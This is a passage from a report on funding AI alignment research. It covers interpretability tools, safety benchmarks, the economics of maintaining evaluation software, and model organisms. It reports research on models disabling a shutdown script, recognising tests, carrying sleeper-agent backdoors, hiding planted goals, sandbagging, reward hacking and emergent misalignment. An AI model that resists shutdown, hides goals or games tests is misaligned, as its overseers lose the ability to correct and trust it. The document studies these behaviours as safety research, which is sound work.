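The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the network for using many entries at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers then look at which texts make a given entry large and try to name the concept it represents.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is twice (0.6, 0.8), so that direction alone describes it perfectly. For the activation (1.3, 1.6), using only (0.6, 0.8) leaves a squared error of about 0.006, while using both (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves none. Using more directions lowers the error but makes the description less sparse, and therefore harder to read.

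Researchers compared designs by their error at a given level of sparsity, and by how much worse the model's predictions became when the approximation replaced the real activation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that improved these numbers. But nobody knew how much more researchers could do with a reconstruction that was better but still far from perfect. A perfect one would have been extremely useful, but it was never realistic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work, Neel Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

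The team learned more once it asked what the tool could do. It compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods, including two standard ones, linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe detects a concept by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights that researchers fit to labelled examples. A steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting kinds of prompt. Researchers add it to or subtract it from later activations to change what the model does.

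| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept in unfamiliar kinds of text | The team predicted that they would generalise better, but they mostly did not |
| Making a model forget chosen knowledge | Poor results |
| Detecting personal information | Better in one outside study, but worse on its English-only data |
| Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested | No better than a simple steering vector |
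| Finding things nobody had thought to look for | Useful |

The last row includes some striking findings. Sparse autoencoders showed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and they helped researchers extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. A closely related method revealed that a model was planning ahead. Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses about a system but perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

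A likely reason is that a probe is trained on examples of the concept, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. The concept may be spread over several of the autoencoder's entries or missing from all of them. The team noticed that larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the reconstruction error, so a low error does not guarantee that an autoencoder has captured the concept a researcher needs.

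Google DeepMind's team moved most of its effort elsewhere. It concluded that the results did not justify how much the field was investing in the tool, though not that the tool was useless. Interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast. Wiblin also reported that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field, which seeks a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead.

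The episode supports part of the charge against enablers, because many people spent months improving a measurable quantity that did not show whether the tool was useful. But it does not show that bad incentives were responsible. The team says Google gives it a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact, so its members were not chasing grants or user numbers. They chose a poor measure because it was available and seemed reasonable. If so, a funder cannot prevent drift just by choosing sincere people. It also has to ask early what a better score would allow someone to do.

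The team also found its own mistake within about a year by running comparisons that took fairly few resources. It could have run many of them in the first few months.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Richard Ren and colleagues looked for a similar problem in safety evaluations. In *Safetywashing* (2024), they argued that a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, because many safety benchmarks measure much the same thing as tests of general ability. They checked this in three steps:

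1. They collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those tests that best accounts for the differences between models. Each model's value on that combination became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no consistent relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

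Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A research group could therefore have improved its score just by switching to a more capable model.

Ren and colleagues also found that two measures of calibration can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation with capability above 0.9, while a direct measure of calibration error had one of only about 0.2. Suppose one model is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second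 model gets a better score just for being right more often.

Some benchmarks correlated negatively with general capability. More capable models contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so they scored worse on a test that counts such knowledge as a danger. A developer therefore could not use that test to pass off general progress as safety progress.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because people are better off if models repeat fewer falsehoods, whatever the cause. But AI companies already spend enormous sums on capability, so a safety funder would add little by paying for progress on such a benchmark. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero. The correlation also depends on which models researchers include. The 2021 paper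 that introduced TruthfulQA found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found three years later.

Since then, capability has distorted safety scores in a more worrying way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising them. Correlations among earlier models would not have revealed this problem, because the ability that caused it was new.

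### The proxy-task method

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed a way to notice drift sooner, based on its experience with sparse autoencoders. The method has four parts:

1. Researchers state a safety goal, which the team calls a North Star. It may be something they cannot test yet, such as making future models unable to tell that they are in a test.
2. They choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models. The task is a good one only if success would make them more confident of having moved towards the goal.
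3. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. They develop something new only when those fail.
4. They set a time limit. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether an approach shows promise, and drops it if not.

The team applied this to a case where a model seemed to resist being shut down. The safety goal was to be able to tell whether alarming behaviour is misaligned or has a harmless explanation. A company that caught a model sabotaging its monitoring software would need to know quickly which it was, and to convince others.

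For the proxy task, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a simulated computer terminal, where it had to run a command to get each new problem. The instructions warned that the computer would shut down after a certain request, before the model had finished. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even after the researchers had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

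Examining the internals of a model that size takes a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its reasoning. The model appeared confused because it could not follow both of its instructions, which were to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If that explanation was right, telling the model which instruction took priority should change its behaviour. The researchers added a sentence saying that the shutdown took absolute priority, and the model complied every time. They stopped there because the simple method had answered the question.

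The confusion explains Gemini's behaviour in this setting, but other models may resist shutdown for other reasons. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers could not examine those models internally, but they guessed that a model trained heavily on programming might treat the shutdown script as another puzzle to solve.

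Some projects cannot start with a task because nobody knows what they will find. The team suggests that these projects begin with a fixed period of open exploration, after which researchers look for a task that their discovery helps with. The task can be as simple as a prediction that could turn out wrong. Researchers who have no task when the period ends may extend it only once.

The method is compatible with funding enablers, provided researchers have first identified what is holding up work on proxy tasks. The team then welcomes new infrastructure and datasets that would speed up that work. It is more sceptical of toy models, very small language models and artificial model organisms, because their quirks may not appear in frontier models, and it wants a stronger case for the goal and task of such projects. In their experiments with parentheses, for example, Wang and Murfet already made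 a prediction that could fail, but under this rule they would also have to explain how success would bring researchers closer to controlling a large model.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working full-time on this kind of interpretability by the end of 2025. The category includes work that began before Google DeepMind's post, so the estimate does not show how many people the proposal persuaded.

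### Whether the metric displaces understanding

Some interpretability researchers think that judging work by measurable tasks could do as much harm as the drift it is meant to prevent. A steering vector can improve a score without teaching anyone much about how the model works, and researchers who find real structure inside a model may still not beat a simple method at anything. If funders use only scores to decide which projects continue, projects that aim at understanding will lose out, because examining a model's internals takes more work than writing a better prompt. The field would then select for quick wins, much as Wentworth's funders selected for Bob.

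The same pressure can favour tools that nobody should fully trust. Some new methods train one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary words. These descriptions can help an auditor score higher on the task, but they may also include reasoning that the activations do not contain. The auditor could not tell from the score which descriptions were invented.

Google DeepMind's team partly answers this concern by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. In another kind of test, a researcher who claims to understand a behaviour predicts the effect of a particular change to the model. Such tests work for claims specific enough to produce a prediction soon. They help less with the open-ended science that Ngo defends, where useful predictions may come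 only after years of work.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives some reason to think that understanding a network can produce competitive results. It recounts that in 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier than any before it by using a new way to see which parts of an image a network relied on. But the improvement was in capability, as it was with induction heads.

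Researchers who do similar work also disagree about when to use a measurable task. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which had five members, usually starts with an interesting behaviour and tries many methods until it understands it. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking the result but not very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind's researchers regard his team as unusually successful at this, but still think most people need more structure. A funder could likewise give proven teams more freedom, though it would need to be sure that their record consists of more than publications.

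A harder problem is that people can optimise the proxy. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only notices when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases and still miss a model that plans its deception without writing it out. The hidden-goal experiment had a milder version of this weakness. A small part of the training data was obviously suspicious, and the researchers had access to it, so some of them could find the goal with little more than a clever text search. Such a search would not help find a goal that arose by accident, without such documents in the training data.

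The team advises researchers to keep attacking their own results, to test them on different data and to change the task when it stops reflecting the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the method, finds this advice inadequate because the team never explains how anyone would notice that a task had stopped reflecting the goal. The people best placed to notice often have results that depend on the task. One remedy is to pay a separate group to build a second task for the same goal and keep it secret until the tool is finished. If the tool does well on the public task and badly on the secret one, its makers have probably fitted it to quirks of the public task. Neither task can represent every feature of future models, so both could still be wrong in the same way.

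### What a funder could write into a grant

A funder can apply most of this without adopting the whole method. The grant agreement for an enabler could name a user, a decision the tool should change, and a condition for stopping.

The user should be a particular team with a present need, rather than "the alignment community". Letters of support are easy to write, so a funder could ask the team to commit some staff time to a trial. Apollo Research's three-month trial of Inspect is an example of such a commitment. The team should also describe what it does now, because the new tool has to beat that, and the sparse autoencoder results show that a simple alternative can work well.

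The user's decision should depend on what the tool finds. For a tool that searches for hidden goals, the decision might be whether an AI company delays releasing a model. If the company would release the model whatever the tool found, making the tool more accurate would not affect the decision, even if the work led to many papers. For an evaluation, the funder could also ask how strongly its scores correlate with general capability, and for an explanation if the correlation is high.

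The stopping condition should compare the tool with the user's current method. Suppose auditors look for goals that other researchers planted in 40 models, using the new tool on 20 and only simple methods on the rest. If they find 14 goals with the tool and 8 without it, the difference is about two standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive. A smaller difference could easily be chance, so the funder might pay for a larger trial before deciding. If there is no difference, the grant ends. The funder should agree on these thresholds before the work starts, while nobody has a result to defend.

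These terms suit software and evaluations better than theory. A theorist's work may have no users for years, and a funder who insisted on naming one would mostly receive invented answers. For theory, the agreement could instead name a prediction and the result that would make the researcher abandon the idea.

A stopping condition could also recreate the problem that Wentworth described. If Alice failed to meet hers, the field would lose someone who had just learned why an important problem is hard. The funder can avoid this by continuing to support Alice after it stops funding her approach. It could pay her to write up why the approach failed, then fund her for a further period to try something else on the same problem.

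## Whether shared enablers are underfunded

A funder has to decide whether enablers need more money than they already get. The usual argument that they do comes from the economics of public goods. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Paul Samuelson supplied the first half of that definition in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

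A laptop is worth buying if its owner values it above its price. Samuelson showed that a public good, which everyone can share, is worth providing whenever its total benefit to all users exceeds its cost. But each user normally pays only for their own benefit, which may be too small to justify the cost.

### Ten groups and one tool

Suppose a tool costs 1,000 to build and would save each of ten research groups 200. Together the groups would save 2,000, so the tool is worth building. But a group that built it alone would lose 800, so no group does.

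If the ten groups split the cost equally, each would pay 100 and come out 100 ahead. But if nine groups went ahead without the tenth, they would pay about 111 each and the tenth would get its 200 without paying. Any group that expects the others to pay does better by staying out, and if they all wait, nobody builds the tool. One remedy is for each group to promise 100 on condition that all ten do the same. A group that refuses then loses its own gain too, but a single slow or stubborn group can stop the project.

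An outside funder can pay the 1,000, but first has to find out what the tool is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who expect to pay in proportion to their benefit have a reason to understate it. Groups that expect a grant to cover everything have a reason to overstate it. If each of the ten groups would gain only 80, the total benefit is 800 and the funder should refuse, but all ten might still write enthusiastic letters of support.

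Sometimes one user gains enough from a shared good to provide it for everyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea from the economist Mancur Olson to powerful states. It also works for research groups. If one of the ten groups gained 1,200 from the tool, that group would build it alone and the other nine could use it free. But it would still leave out anything that mostly helped the others. A manual that costs 100 to write and is worth 20 to each group would be worth having, but no single group would gain enough to write it.

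### Which enablers are public goods

Only some enablers fit the definition.

| Enabler | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep people out? | Economists' term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code and theory | No | No | Public good |
| Hosted computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Secret test questions | Only if use exposes them | Yes | Club good |
| Maintainers' time on an open project | Yes | Not easily | Common resource |

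Computing power is the clearest exception. Two groups can't use the same hour on a processor, so a funder who wants to supply ten groups has to pay for ten groups' worth. Samuelson's argument therefore doesn't support funding computing power, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

Open-weight models combine a public good with a private one. Anyone can copy the file, but someone has to pay for the hardware to run it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such models "impure public goods" for this reason and compare them to a free library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a guide.

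Test questions are different again, because sharing can destroy their value. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a question distinguishes between AI systems as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best systems. The function φ is largest when the two are equal. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for example because it appeared in training data. At an exposure of 0.5, a question of exactly the right difficulty has lost half its value. The maker therefore has to keep the questions away from many of the people who would like to use them.

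Some tests lose less value than others when AI companies train on them. Jay, who heads technology and standards for Inspect Evals, the shared collection of tests that run on Inspect, suggests that before publishing a test, authors ask whether they would mind companies training on it. They might mind if it tests advanced mathematics, but welcome it if it tests moral reasoning under uncertainty.

### Why the gap might be wider in alignment

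Esposito and Zhang also model how much a private maker invests in keeping a benchmark valid. For society, the ideal level of spending is the point at which another pound adds only a pound of benefit. A maker who captures only a share α of the benefit stops earlier, when α times the extra benefit equals the extra cost. For example, if the benefit grows with the square root of spending, a maker who captures half of it spends a quarter of the ideal amount, and one who captures a tenth spends 1%.

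The underinvestment follows directly from the assumption that α is below 1, so the model is not evidence that the gap is large. The size of the gap depends on how much of the value they create makers capture, and there are some reasons to think that people who build alignment tools capture little.

Maintenance earns little academic credit. A researcher can publish a paper about a new evaluation, but usually not about the weeks spent fixing it after an update to other software breaks it. Arcadia Impact maintains Inspect Evals for the UK AI Security Institute. Its funding request, *Inspect Evals*, complains that research code is "notoriously low quality" and that authors have too little incentive to test it thoroughly. An update to Hugging Face's software stopped some evaluations from working. Some faults are worse because they change a score without anyone noticing, and governments use these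 tests to assess models before release.

Grants for this work can also be very short. Anthony Duong, a software engineer, received $10,000 at a time to improve Inspect, when a comparable industry salary would have been about $15,000 a month. He reports in *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* that he worked for seven months instead of the planned two, the last five unpaid. Inspect's maintainers and related projects accepted 56 of his contributions, and Meridian Labs based parts of two software packages on his work. A funder who looked only at the finished software would not see the funding shortage, because Duong made up for it by working unpaid.

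AI companies also keep many of their best tools and models to themselves. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* argues that most analysis of AI systems happens privately inside the companies that deploy them, which creates a conflict of interest. Tan and colleagues add that outside auditors often cannot verify which version of a model they are testing, and that companies can withdraw the auditors' access. More grant money would not fix much of this, because a funder can pay outsiders to build a better tool but can't buy them access to an internal model that a company refuses to share.

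### What governments and companies already give away

Many free enablers already exist, although the economic argument suggests they should be scarce. The UK government built Inspect, and Anthropic released Petri. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, so other researchers don't have to train their own.

The supply is fairly concentrated. Of 20 Inspect extensions that UK AISI listed before Petri changed hands, Meridian Labs made seven, UK AISI made six, and seven other makers made one each. UK AISI comes close to Olson's exception, because it tests models as part of its job and would need much of this software even if nobody else used it.

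Companies have their own reasons to release tools. One is credibility, since outsiders have good reason to doubt a company that evaluates its own model with its own secret test. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that the tool would stay independent of any AI company and its results would be seen as neutral. Anthropic had earlier donated the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation.

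Open tools also help with recruitment. Many researchers want to work where they can publish, and an applicant who already knows a company's software needs less training. Outside users also provide free labour. The Institute's work on making Petri's scenarios more realistic also helped Anthropic, and one of the Institute's engineers told Arcadia Impact that bug reports from users of Inspect Evals had helped guide the development of Inspect itself. A company may also want the software used with its product to be cheap, because customers who can easily test a model are more likely to pay for it.

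These motives are stronger for some enablers than for others. A company has little reason to publish a tool that reveals how it trains its models, or a test on which its own model does badly. The motives also weaken after release, because a launch attracts far more applicants and attention than answering bug reports does two years later.

Tan and colleagues worry that volunteers who build open tools end up helping companies whose models are closed. For safety tools, helping those companies is partly the aim, since they build the most capable models. But the help they get is also a good reason to ask them to pay for some of the upkeep.

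### Who pays for maintenance

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures on the upkeep of Inspect Evals. Volunteers join a five-week programme in which they rewrite a published test to run on Inspect. Someone then runs leading models on part of the test and checks that the scores are within 5% of the published ones. Larger differences are fairly common, because papers often leave out the exact settings used, and each difference has to be investigated. To save money, contributors often check only 10–20% of the questions or spend at most $100, so they can miss rare faults. When the code changes, somebody has to repeat the manual tests. Each test a volunteer adds therefore gives the maintainers more work for as long as people use it.

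In 2025, Arcadia Impact asked the Institute to fund an increase in its own staff from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3. It got enough for 1.2 because of the Institute's budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT. The contract for September to November was £53,000. Arcadia calculated that its engineers needed at least 68 hours to answer more than 80% of bug reports and code submissions on time, but expected them to have fewer than 45.

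Arcadia then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where selected people distribute donors' money, and raised the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000, but both thought a larger funder should take over. Hobbhahn suggested giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

The extra money brought the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three people. At that rate, a full year would cost £360,000, less than the Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000. The field can afford this, but no funder had taken responsibility for funding it every year.

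The users also illustrate the free-rider problem. They include METR, the think tank RAND, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for testing AI. CAISI based its version of a cybersecurity test on the public copy in Inspect Evals. These organisations were entitled to use the free software, and none of them had to maintain it. If 12 large users split the yearly cost equally, each would pay £30,000. They would not need to charge anyone else, and a fee would keep out individual researchers whose use of the code adds almost no cost.

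In May 2026, the collection stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code themselves and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that it had become unsustainable to maintain quality and compatibility in a single package, which by then held more than 120 evaluations. (UK AISI's figure is more than 1,000, so the two evidently count differently.) The maintainers blamed conflicts between the programs that different tests rely on, and checks that were too slow to apply to every submission, but not a lack of money. The new system makes it easier to share a test and prevents one test from breaking another, but it leaves more of the upkeep to authors, who get little credit for it.

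ETO took two tools for tracking AI software and companies offline, as it announced in *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT*. Users can still download the data, but nobody will update it. Neither was an alignment tool, and there seems to be no count of abandoned alignment tools. The case for a maintenance gap therefore rests mainly on Inspect Evals and on people like Duong. These examples show that a widely used tool can struggle to raise small sums, but not how often this happens.

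### Paying for independence

Anthropic built Petri but could not make it neutral while controlling it. Handing the project to Meridian Labs ended that control, but Meridian still has to pay people to develop the tool. If most of that money came from the companies whose models Petri tests, outsiders could reasonably doubt its independence again.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged that METR is not immune from conflicting incentives. She wrote that it accepts donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and keeps such donations below half of its funding. METR also relies on AI companies for free access to their models.

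Charities and governments have a stronger reason to pay for independence from companies than for new tools, because a company may well build a useful tool without a grant but can't provide funding that is independent of itself.

### Proposals to fund evaluation as public infrastructure

Several proposals would have governments fund evaluation as they fund roads or measurement standards. Esposito and Zhang want sustained public or quasi-public investment in pools of test questions that experts keep replacing. An independent body would keep the questions secret but publish how it chooses and scores them, so outsiders could check the procedure without exposing the questions.

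Abbas and colleagues want something similar for the many existing private tests. Outsiders have no standard way to run a model on these tests without risking leaks. They also propose a shared database of trusted results, so that organisations do not each pay to run the same test on the same model.

The US government has started a small version of such a service. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now lets researchers test models in an isolated environment on data that the models should not have seen, Defense One (2026) reported in July. The service's first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet help much with alignment.

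CAISI, which is part of NIST, has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, according to the think tank IFP. Two-thirds of it comes from that year's appropriation and the rest from a loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes proposals to write CAISI's role into law and to increase its budget several-fold. A bill before Congress, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, has provisions for CAISI and for AI testbeds at NIST and the Department of Energy.

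IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious plan for an expanded "CAISI+" with sustained funding, better pay for specialists, and secure computers for testing companies' private models. According to the version FAS published, voluntary reports from companies cannot replace continuous independent assessment, and work on the secure computers should start early because they take a long time to build.

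Most of these American plans put national security and the measurement of capabilities first. An agency that tests secret models on secret data may make good decisions, but outside researchers can use only what it publishes. Public money can also be unstable. Arcadia's staffing fell because of budget limits at a government institute, the kind of funder that these proposals rely on. A multi-year grant for upkeep might do more for alignment researchers than a larger agency whose budget changes every year.

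Tan and colleagues would go further and have governments pay to run and adapt open models for the public. This would help researchers who cannot afford the hardware, but the cost would rise with every additional user, whereas another download of Inspect costs almost nothing.

### Whether enablers are more underfunded than other research

Even a clear shortage of money for enablers would not show that they should get the next grant, because other work is short of money too. The Alignment Project rejected most of its applicants, who must have included many people working on complete solutions. Funding is also scarce outside research. Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning professionals to AI safety, closed for lack of funding after speaking to 311 of them.

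The public-goods argument also applies to complete solutions. Blomquist and colleagues point out that companies may underinvest in AI safety generally, because they bear the costs while everyone shares the benefits. If the Alignment Research Center published a working method for predicting catastrophic behaviour, any developer could use it without leaving less for the others, just as with Inspect.

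Suppose the next £1 million spent on a shared tool would produce benefits worth £3 million, and the same sum spent on a complete solution would produce £5 million. Both are underfunded, since each is worth more than it costs, but the funder should choose the complete solution. A funder needs estimates of both returns to conclude that enablers should come first.

Companies' incentives also leave it unclear whether enablers or complete solutions are more neglected. A company that could align highly capable systems would have a more trustworthy product to sell, so it has a reason to fund complete solutions itself, which would leave enablers more neglected. But companies already release tools, and a theoretical programme with a small chance of success in ten years offers them little in return.

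Funders do not seem to neglect enablers as a whole. Among the Alignment Project awards classified earlier, enablers clearly outnumbered complete solutions. Some organisations that measure AI progress have also raised large sums. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is more than 60% of the Alignment Project's budget, though the grant may cover several years. METR received about $17 million of the $38 million that a group of donors committed to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Neither sum was mainly for alignment tools, but both show that donors will pay for shared measurement when a well-known organisation provides it. Funding looks scarcer for maintaining code that many groups use but none owns.

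The Alignment Project could provide better evidence, because it shortlisted 41 applications that did not get a grant. If the Institute published how many of these were for enablers and how many were for complete solutions, along with their reviewers' scores, other funders could see which kind of good proposal more often goes unfunded.

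## Whether results on model organisms carry over to real systems

Even a neglected enabler is a poor use of money if its results mislead people, and critics suspect that model organisms do this. Developers checking a frontier model need methods that find or remove misalignment nobody planted, but researchers often develop those methods on model organisms, whose faults they already know. If those methods also work on accidental misalignment, one set of organisms can help every group developing them. Otherwise, those groups could spend years perfecting methods that fail when a company needs them.

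Even if results on model organisms don't carry over to real systems, one organism is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, which was part of the aim of the 2023 proposal for model organisms. But a funder who pays for a shared set of them is mainly buying a testbed, and methods have to rank in roughly the same order on the testbed as on real models.

### Three early experiments

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger's team in January 2024. Even after safety training, its models kept putting security flaws in code when the date appeared to be in the following year. The team tested prompts with and without this trigger, which shows whether the models write bad code only when triggered or all the time. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that the models also stayed about as capable as before, with scores on general tests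 moving by 1–6% in either direction.

Later work suggests that this persistence is a feature of some organisms, not of misalignment in general. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models that became broadly misaligned after training on bad answers to one kind of task. Most attempts to realign them cut the misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary safety training rarely includes a sleeper agent's trigger, so it has few chances to correct the behaviour. A funder who knew of only one of these experiments would draw the wrong conclusion about how well safety training works.

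In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published the hidden-goal experiment, an auditing game. They trained a model to please the reward model (the program that scores answers during training) and not to admit that this was its goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams searched for the goal without knowing what it was, and three found it. Successful methods included reading the model's activations with sparse autoencoders and searching its training data. The auditors' access matters in such games. In a later game, conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Human teams cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have since replaced them with AI investigators.

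In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues built model organisms that show emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. The three published organisms that other researchers often study are small add-ons to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) put 168 questions on other subjects to organisms of these three types and collected eight answers to each question.

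| Training data | Misaligned answers out of 1,344 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 360 | 26.8% |
| Financial advice | 464 | 34.5% |
| Extreme sports | 367 | 27.3% |

The rate depends heavily on the model. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) cites rates below 10% for Llama and Gemma models trained on the sports advice. It also reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. So the effect doesn't require malicious training data, and a low rate may be weak evidence of how dangerous the data was.

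The three organisms are also less varied than they look. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training moved their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random add-ons. Methods that detect this direction should carry over well if accidental misalignment also moves a model that way. Otherwise, success on all three organisms is little more evidence than success on one.

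### Comparing audit methods across many organisms

Researchers can partly guard against the quirks of a single organism by testing on dozens. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that demonstrate it and in others with documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, some with only examples of evasive answers and others with a tougher method that also penalises confessions.

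An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with the help of one extra tool and made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings, which the model being questioned continued as plain text outside the chat format. A tool that steered the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

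Success rates differed widely between training methods. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had the tougher training. The best tool reached 86.6% on the first group. On the second, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A team that tested only on the first group would have recommended a tool that adds little or nothing to plain conversation on the second, and nobody knows which group a misaligned frontier model would resemble.

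Some of these differences could arise because one training method produces a stronger behaviour than another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training so that nearly all organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They trained 61 small organisms, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. How easily researchers could detect a quirk from a model's activations still varied widely with the training method, and the methods ranked differently for different quirks. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

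Their most realistic method altered part of a model's original training data, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. The resulting organisms were usually among the hardest to interpret. Organisms that learned a quirk by imitating another organism's answers were also hard to interpret. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, revealed the quirk in these organisms 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the others. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training texts have an unnatural style, which the imitating organisms do not pick up.

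This experiment is the best evidence that common model organisms make some tools look more effective than they are. But its models had only about a billion parameters, and a quirk such as a fondness for submarines does not require a model to deceive anyone. The experiment also cannot show how hard it would be to detect a trait that arose by accident, because the researchers chose every quirk.

Attempts to remove misalignment have similarly varied results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports on several methods that train a model to be more consistent. Two reduced reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score) in 80% of runs, and two reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. But all of the methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. A developer who had tested one of them only on reward-hacking models could have made a sycophantic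 model worse by using it.

### How organisms differ from ordinary models

Planted traits may be stored differently from learned ones. Julian Minder and colleagues found that training on a narrow subject leaves a trace in a model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. Researchers can often tell what the training was about by subtracting the original model's activations from the organism's. Accidental misalignment might develop gradually over a long and varied training run and leave no such trace. Frontier developers may also have no clean version of the model to compare with, and Szablewski and colleagues found that most of their tools worked much worse without one.

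This is partly why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind does not count constructed model organisms among its "robustly useful settings", the settings it trusts to yield findings that matter for future systems. Nanda did, however, co-author the paper on model organisms for emergent misalignment.

Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted trait. Wang and colleagues retested 80 published organisms that had learned to follow a secret rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a car. Many had become bad at explaining themselves because their training consisted of one-word answers. They scored 46.7% of the original model's level on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. An auditor who asks such a model for its reasons may get none, which makes conversation look like a worse audit method than it is. Training on pairs of better and worse answers avoided much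 of this damage.

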